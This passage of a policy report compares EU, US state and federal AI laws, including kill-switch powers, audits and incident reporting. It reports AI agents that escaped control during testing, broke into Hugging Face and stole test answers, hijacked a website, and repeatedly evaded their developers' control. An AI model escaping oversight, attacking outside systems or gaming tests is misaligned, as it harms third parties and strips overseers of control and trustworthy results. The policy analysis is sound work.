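The rules on general-purpose models may also have avoided delay for ordinary reasons. They cover a small number of developers, a single office in Brussels enforces them, and the code of practice was ready. The developers' duties had applied since August 2025, and only the Commission's power to enforce them had yet to begin. The high-risk rules cover a huge number of suppliers and users, supervised by authorities in 27 countries, so they would have been harder to start on time even without warnings about superintelligence.

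The warnings might still have affected which rules the EU was willing to delay. If negotiators felt that they couldn't be seen to relax the rules on the most dangerous models, the hiring and credit rules would have been the easier concession to business. Critics could support this account with minutes or memoirs showing that negotiators made such a trade. But even that trade would not necessarily mean that the warnings harmed job applicants, because the companies had wanted both sets of rules paused and might have won both delays without the warnings.

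The same package expanded the restrictions on AI used to make intimate deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes. The package also simplified duties for smaller organisations. European legislators were evidently still willing to act on present harms that outraged voters, even while they gave companies more time to deal with discrimination, which is less visible.

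### The liability bill

The EU made its larger retreat from helping people injured by AI in February 2025, when the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm involving AI. One of the Commission's examples was a job applicant who suffered discrimination because of recruitment software.

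Such an applicant may have a good case but be unable to prove it, because the evidence is inside the employer's or developer's systems. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the applicant then showed that the company had breached a relevant duty, and that the breach had probably affected the system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise.

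The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the bill. Axel Voss, the German conservative steering it through the Parliament, objected that dropping it would benefit only the big technology companies. On the accountability scale, this was a loss of compensation for victims. It looks at first like the exchange that critics of the warnings fear, in which frontier models get new rules but ordinary people get fewer remedies.

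The timing does not fit that explanation. The Commission withdrew the bill just as catastrophic warnings were becoming less popular with politicians. At the AI summit in Paris that week, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and he attacked excessive regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that the EU was yielding to American pressure and said it wanted to be more competitive. Neither politician was warning of catastrophe, whichever of them had more influence on the decision.

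Injured Europeans have another way to seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm from a defective product without proving that the company was at fault. The parents of a teenager harmed by a chatbot might be able to use it, as American families have tried to use product liability law in US courts. The rejected job applicant could not, because the directive does not count discrimination on its own as damage.

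### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The rules on general-purpose models were first seriously tested within months of becoming enforceable. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that by October 2026 the AI Office was looking into the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies to its questions. Formal investigations could begin that month, and the companies could be fined up to 3% of yearly sales if they had broken the rules.

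Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during a test. But one of the two OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems was already on sale, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI might answer that it never meant to test anything in the real world. That would be an odd use of an exemption for laboratory work, since the experiment got out of the laboratory, but the Act's wording may favour OpenAI.

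If the Commission goes ahead, it will use these rules against two of the companies whose leaders have warned most prominently about catastrophe. That would fit the prediction of stricter oversight better than either prediction of capture. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, impose fines and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The rules on frontier models therefore cover the first four steps of the accountability scale, although the Commission had not yet fined anyone under them.

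The investigations would not directly help someone unfairly rejected by hiring software. National authorities will handle most of those cases, so the AI Office's work on escaped agents need not take inspectors away from them. But those authorities cannot enforce the high-risk rules yet, because companies have until December 2027 to comply.

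## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no national counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so most of its rules on frontier models come from three states. California and New York enacted theirs in late 2025, and Illinois followed in mid-2026. All three laws draw heavily on SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Successive versions of the bills show which duties legislators dropped and sometimes suggest who wanted them removed.

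### SB 1047 and the "kill switch"

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, had an unusually direct link to the warnings. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement nine months earlier.

In its final form, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. According to Legal Dive, the bill also required developers to have yearly outside audits from 2026 and to be able to shut a model down quickly, a requirement that became known as the "kill switch".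 The state could have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

Earlier versions of the bill would also have created a state agency for frontier models, made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and let the attorney general seek penalties before a model had hurt anyone. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators removed the agency and had the state punish developers for actual catastrophes instead of policing their precautions in advance. Legislators removed the agency and the perjury provision in August. Fortune (2024) credits Anthropic with a large part in the amendments, which clarified that the state would not punish a company unless its model harmed the public. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not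 explicitly support it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed even the softer bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Elon Musk supported it. Pho reports that eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill, an unusual intervention in state legislation. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, said it would "kill California tech", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

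Newsom vetoed SB 1047, including its "kill switch" requirement, on 29 September 2024 (PYMNTS, *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill*). He complained that the bill ignored smaller models. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his site thezvi, did not believe him, arguing that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered more companies. The law Newsom signed a year later supports Mowshowitz's view, since it also covers only the largest models.

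### What SB 53 lost before Newsom signed it

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and some outside verification. Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a short bill on whistleblowers and a public computing service, and in July he added duties based on the report. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the wider shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the fight over SB 1047.

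Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists what the bill lost late in its passage:

- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
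- Some kinds of incident would count only if they actually caused harm.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- The public would no longer see risk assessments for models that developers use only internally, although the state would receive confidential summaries.
- Developers could escape penalties for false statements that they had made reasonably and in good faith.
- Cities and counties lost the power to make their own rules on frontier models.

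An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators had removed these too.

The committee lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, among its opponents. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* says OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with the state's rules if it had joined the EU's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. Granting that request would have left California with little to enforce against the largest developers.

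By November 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the academics who led Newsom's group, was chief global affairs officer at Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates. Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, also co-wrote the Carnegie report on how California should implement the law, with Ziosi and others. He took the job after the group's 2025 report came out, and nothing suggests that he shaped that report to suit Anthropic. Still, Anderljung and colleagues had such moves in mind when they proposed waiting periods for former regulators.

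### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Democrats Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill passed without the audit requirements and whistleblower protections in earlier versions.

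New York's bill was still tougher than California's SB 53. In September, the San Francisco Public Press noted that New York's bill required companies to report incidents that could have caused serious harm, while California had weakened its hacking provision so that it applied only when someone was physically hurt.

Most of the difference soon disappeared. New York's governor can ask for amendments to a bill before signing it, and in October 2025 MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, thought this might bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. They dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's,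 and added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

Anthropic had taken no official position on the bill in June 2025, but its co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and might hurt small companies. Bores rejected this criticism because the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version that Hochul signed, and both asked for a federal law.

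### Illinois restores the audit

Illinois based its law, SB 315, on the other two, according to KPMG (2026). Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* describes the bill as setting a reporting deadline of 72 hours, or 24 when there may be an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The important addition is a mandatory independent audit for large frontier developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed unsuccessfully for audits in California and New York.

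SB 315 has little in common with SB 3444, the liability shield OpenAI had backed earlier in 2026, or with SB 3261, the bill Anthropic had preferred. OpenAI nevertheless endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism".

The table gives SB 1047 as it stood at the veto and the RAISE Act after its amendments.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
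|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 | Large frontier developers, defined much as in SB 53 |
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Nearly identical to SB 53 | Nearly identical to SB 53 |
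| Main duties | Safety plan, yearly audit, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | The same, plus an independent audit |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Enforcement close to the other two laws |
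| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Enforcement close to the other two laws |
| New right for victims to sue | No | No | No | None in the shared model |
| Steps of the accountability scale | Disclosure, outside checking, some power to stop a model, penalties | Disclosure, penalties | Disclosure, penalties, limited checking by a state office | Disclosure, outside checking, penalties |

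SB 1047 gets only partial credit for the power to stop a model because the attorney general would have needed a court order. None of these measures helps victims directly, but SB 53 leaves their existing rights unchanged, so someone injured by a frontier model can still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law. SB 3444 would have removed much of that right to sue.

The thresholds could exclude dangerous models as well as small companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 comparison, critics of SB 1047 told legislators that a fixed computing-power threshold might miss smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. The same objection applies to the laws that followed.

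### Complaints under SB 53, but no announced penalty

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and within six weeks OpenAI faced its first public accusation of violating it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute between OpenAI and its accuser, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Its safety framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

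OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and it had no definitive test for such independence. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

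The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53, which holds developers to frameworks they write themselves. If a court accepts ambiguity in OpenAI's framework as a defence, other developers will have good reason to write theirs vaguely. Without the law, though, OpenAI could have broken even a clear promise about its safeguards with little legal risk.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including assessments of loss-of-control risks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). California had announced no penalty over either complaint by early December. New York could not yet penalise anyone under the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

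SB 53 also did little to help after the break-in at Hugging Face. State officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, probably because of a late amendment. The law treats a loss of control as reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents had stolen test answers. Mission Local reported that the law also failed to cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and an earlier one in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The amendment that kept internal risk assessments from the public also mattered, because one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

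California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026, relying on laws older than SB 53. The first page of Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would probably not have required reports on most of those episodes unless somebody was hurt. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

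### The kill switch returns

In his order of 18 September, Newsom asked state agencies to work out how California could require a kill switch and outside evaluation of models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The resulting recommendations, published in November, would restore much of what California's bills had lost. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), they include mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. They would also shorten the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

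Newsom's advisers also went beyond SB 1047 by proposing that officials be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and to limit the use of AI to design AI. The shutdown power would involve several kinds of intervention rather than a single switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

The state would license auditors, and might assign them to companies so that developers could not choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want to keep working with them.

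The shutdown power was still only a recommendation in early December. Legislators were due back on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, had promised to work with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". If the legislators pass both the shutdown power and the audits, California's law will reach the first four steps of the accountability scale.

### Whether the developers wanted these laws

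The record from these states offers almost no evidence that incumbents use safety laws to shut out rivals. Every version of SB 53 that imposed safety duties targeted the largest developers, as did the New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI, which had the most to gain from burdening start-ups, opposed both California bills. Clark objected that the RAISE Act might cover too many companies.

The fear of weak rules fits the evidence better. OpenAI resisted the stricter laws and then welcomed a standard based on the milder ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published safety frameworks before any state required it, so SB 53 mostly required them to continue. They resembled Yandle's London weavers, whose cloth already met the standard in Magna Carta, except that the AI standard exempts smaller developers.

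Anthropic's motives are harder to determine. It helped to weaken SB 1047, but it endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI and Meta were still lobbying against the bill. Anthropic may have wanted more than weak rules, since otherwise it could have stayed silent and hoped for another veto. It may also have preferred a mild law to the risk of a harsher one later. Its public statements fit either motive.

OpenAI's motive for its most recent request is also unclear. In August 2026, a month after it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted by Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may have learned something from the incident, but it was also under intense pressure to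 look responsible and would probably have made a similar request whatever it privately wanted.

A law can be modest without having been captured by industry. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for leaving out technical standards, but it does not explain why California cut the fine to a tenth of its earlier level or stopped requiring reports of dangerous incidents that hurt nobody. Those cuts are the best evidence in these statutes for the fear of weak rules, but the organisations that had warned about catastrophe were asking for stronger ones.

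### Chatbots and children in the same sessions

In California, where the legislature spent three years on frontier bills, those bills do not appear to have crowded out laws on present harms. In 2024 Newsom signed bills on AI in political advertising and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). In September 2026, eight days before ordering work on the kill switch, Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology.

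New York enacted rules for AI companions in 2025, requiring operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not talking to a human. The same year, Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional.

Some stronger protections for children were rejected, but apparently not because frontier bills competed with them for attention. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act, which would have barred minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other dangers. He said the bill might amount to a ban on children using chatbots. Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots* reports that he signed a narrower bill by Senator Steve Padilla the same day. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* blames industry lobbying. On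 both frontier AI and children's safety, Newsom vetoed a demanding bill that technology companies disliked and signed a milder one. Industry resistance explains that pattern better than a shortage of attention does.

Padilla's law also lets a person harmed by a violation sue the chatbot's operator for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This law, which addresses a present harm, therefore provides for compensation, the last step of the accountability scale. SB 53, which addresses catastrophe, gives injured people no such right to sue and relies on the attorney general for enforcement.

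## Federal bills and the pre-emption of state law

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for a federal law after New York signed its own. Such a law could extend the states' rules to the whole country, or it could cancel them through pre-emption. Congress decides how far pre-emption goes, and can bar states from legislating on a subject entirely. A federal "floor" lets states add stricter rules, while a "ceiling" does not. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an escaped model, California could still require a report within 48 hours under a floor, but not under a ceiling.

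Pre-emption is the clearest test of how warnings of catastrophe affect accountability, because a federal bill can add duties concerning catastrophe while abolishing state rules that are stricter or deal with other harms. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois added duties without removing existing protections.

### Attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban. Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn but failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. An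 executive order cannot override state laws, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a statute that would override state AI laws.

Supporters of these measures mostly argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Few of them warned of catastrophe, and Sacks, one of the most prominent, dismissed such warnings as fear-mongering. Amodei, who did warn of catastrophe, opposed the ten-year ban in a June 2025 *New York Times* essay, calling it too blunt.

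Fears of extinction therefore did not start the campaign for pre-emption, but they may have made it easier to win. The Senate almost unanimously rejected a ban on state AI laws that offered nothing in return. Legislators have more reason to support a ban that is part of a national safety law.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed new federal rules for AI developers in exchange for limits on state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. Large developers would also have to hire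 outside evaluators licensed by federal officials, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. For three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models, although they could still regulate how people use them.

That ban covered more than catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said it would override AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Training-data summaries can help writers and artists find out whether a developer copied their work, which a plan for preventing biological attacks would not do. The June draft would therefore have done what critics of the warnings fear, by replacing an existing rule about a present harm with new duties about mass death.

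Groups that worry about catastrophe were among the first to object. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, and his organisation ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed its pre-emption clause, telling Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Resistance also came from the right, where Texas congressman Chip Roy called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

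### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier, but the break-in cannot explain the bill's main structure. According to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors developed the bill as part of the June framework, which already included licensed evaluators. Warnings of catastrophe are a more likely influence, because the bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53 and covers events such as a model escaping control or an attack with a weapon built with a model's help.

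The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
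| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a government-licensed evaluator, who reports at least every six months |

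Each year, an auditor would check whether a developer has followed its own framework. A licensed evaluator would report on whether the framework and the developer's precautions are good enough. This would address the main weakness of SB 53, which lets a developer write itself an undemanding plan. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This standard will be hard to apply because the evaluators would have to estimate catastrophic risk twice a year, and Loi and his co-authors complained that such estimates are not based on a record of past cases.

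Evaluators would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and they could lose it if models they had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The developer would still choose its evaluator, so the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described would not disappear, but an evaluator who gave in to it would risk losing its licence.

The reporting rule is stronger than California's in one important respect, because it covers any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not cover, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

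Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that filed a required report 30 days late could owe $30 million. The US attorney general could sue to collect, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and could last 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing at the department, but a court could lift the order before the Secretary made it final only if the developer raised a constitutional claim. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and a judge could overturn it only for reasons such as arbitrariness or illegality. Defying an order could cost $10 million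 a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

The bill does less for injured people. It gives them no new right to sue a developer, although it leaves general state laws such as negligence in place. It also protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the evaluator had deliberately done wrong, not just been careless. The sponsors may have thought that nobody would evaluate models without this protection, but it still limits victims' compensation in return for more outside checking.

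Smaller rivals would bear little of the cost. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies" and not on start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A start-up would owe reports only if it trained a model above the computing threshold. If a large developer's yearly audit cost $10 million, as in Erickson's example, three audits would come to at most 3% of what it had spent on AI over the same three years.

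### What states would lose under FRONTIER

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce consumer and civil rights laws against them.

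FRONTIER's ban is much narrower than the one in the June draft. California's law on training data would probably remain in force, because the summaries it requires have nothing to do with catastrophe. But FRONTIER's ban has no end date, while the June ban would have expired after three years.

For anyone who wants strict oversight, FRONTIER looks like a good trade when compared with the state laws already passed. The three states would lose their own rules on reporting and audits, but the whole country would get similar ones, plus licensed evaluators and a power, which no state yet has, to stop models. The trade looks worse when compared with what California may do next. FRONTIER would prevent the state from adopting the 48-hour reporting deadline and the state-licensed auditors that Newsom's advisers recommended. The shutdown power they proposed might survive because it falls outside the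 three areas, though a developer would probably challenge it in court.

The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them. Until then, states might be unable to fill the gap, because the ban protects AI developers in general, not only those with federal duties.

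Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, nevertheless considers FRONTIER the most promising proposal so far. He likes that evaluators could change their methods as AI changes, without waiting for Congress to rewrite technical standards.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. Merchant called this proposal "a bad joke" because of its high threshold for blocking a model. For a model to be blocked, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

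But FRONTIER has the same threshold, more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and both bills match California's law. An objection that the threshold is too high therefore applies to both. The bills differ much more in who decides whether a model crosses the threshold and in how much the government has to prove.

| Step of the accountability scale | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
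|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Strong: published frameworks and model reports; incidents reported within 72 hours | Partial: national rules on disclosure and incident reporting in place of state ones |
| Outside checking | Strong: yearly audits, plus government-licensed evaluators for the largest developers | Weak: evaluators register but certify themselves, and the government cannot set standards for them |
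| Power to stop a model | Strong: the Commerce Secretary can act at once, and courts review the order later | Weak: the department must first persuade a federal court, which owes it no deference |
| Penalties | Strong: up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Unclear |
| Compensation for victims | None new; existing claims against developers survive, but evaluators are mostly immune | None new; according to Anthropic, state liability law survives |
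| State powers lost | Disclosure, auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risks | Much the same, plus any power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

If an evaluator told the Commerce Department that a newly released model was helping someone make a pathogen, the Secretary could order the company to withdraw the model that day under FRONTIER, and the company would argue its case afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to prepare its own case, separate from the evaluator's, and the model would stay available until a judge agreed to the withdrawal.

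Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill had made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

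Evaluators would need no licence, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but it could switch to a more agreeable one the following year. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the system.

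Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model. His argument is a good one for the states. A state attorney general can already ask a court to restrain a company under ordinary laws, as Rob Bonta did when he sued OpenAI in November, but Anthropic's draft would stop state courts from suspending a model on the ground of catastrophic risk.

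Hashim thought parts of the draft were better than FRONTIER, including its provisions on companies' security, models escaping containment, and AI that automates AI research. But he judged it much weaker overall, and thought its timing especially bad because a summer of break-ins had made stronger laws politically possible.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics a few days later, in a response quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He conceded that the draft's pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's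 ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

He conceded less on the courts. He compared the procedure with how officials handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and said a power to halt models needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz objected that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, and he wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

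Cimino's worry about abuse is reasonable. The Commerce Secretary serves the president, and FRONTIER would let the Secretary keep a company's main product off the market for 45 days with almost no judicial review. Export controls had already taken two of Anthropic's models offline for weeks. But a judge can guard against abuse without ignoring the independent evaluators' expertise or weighing only the harm that an order would do. Reviewing orders in that way protects the developer even when the government is acting in good faith.

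Hashim and Mowshowitz both suspect that Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from the government. Anthropic may also have been guessing what Congress would accept. Cimino said some members were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. His remark is direct evidence that safety duties and pre-emption had become part of one bargain.

Whatever the motive, the company's draft was at odds with its warnings. In September Amodei had warned of a swarm of agents taking over the internet. The text his staff were giving to Congress that autumn would have required the government to win a court case before it could stop such a swarm. Cimino said that the draft was based on an older policy framework and that some ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to include. That explains what the draft left out, but not why someone added a clause against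 state suspensions.

Critics of the warnings can find support in how the draft came about. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amodei later said congressional offices had asked Anthropic for the language. Stoller complained about such reliance by officials on the developer for the rules that would govern it. Anthropic's reputation for taking catastrophe seriously probably made its advice more welcome.

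Yet some of the strongest opposition came from people who share Amodei's fears. Calvin's organisation had co-sponsored two California bills on catastrophic risk, and Mowshowitz had supported the letter from AI company employees. They objected because they believed the warnings and saw that the draft did not match them. The leak is good evidence that an incumbent sought weak rules, but it does not show capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, since no such law has passed. Nor does it support the fear that incumbents want expensive licences to shut out rivals, since Anthropic's draft left out even the licensing of evaluators.

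### Whether Amodei's plan answers the objections

Amodei set out a stronger position in the November essay, and defended it in a post on 7 December after an advocate of tougher rules questioned what Anthropic would really support. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) printed the post in translation. Amodei promised support for five measures:

- risk assessments inside each company
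- mandatory testing and audits
- evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's
- a waiting period to slow down the use of AI to build better AI
- a power to block models for safety reasons

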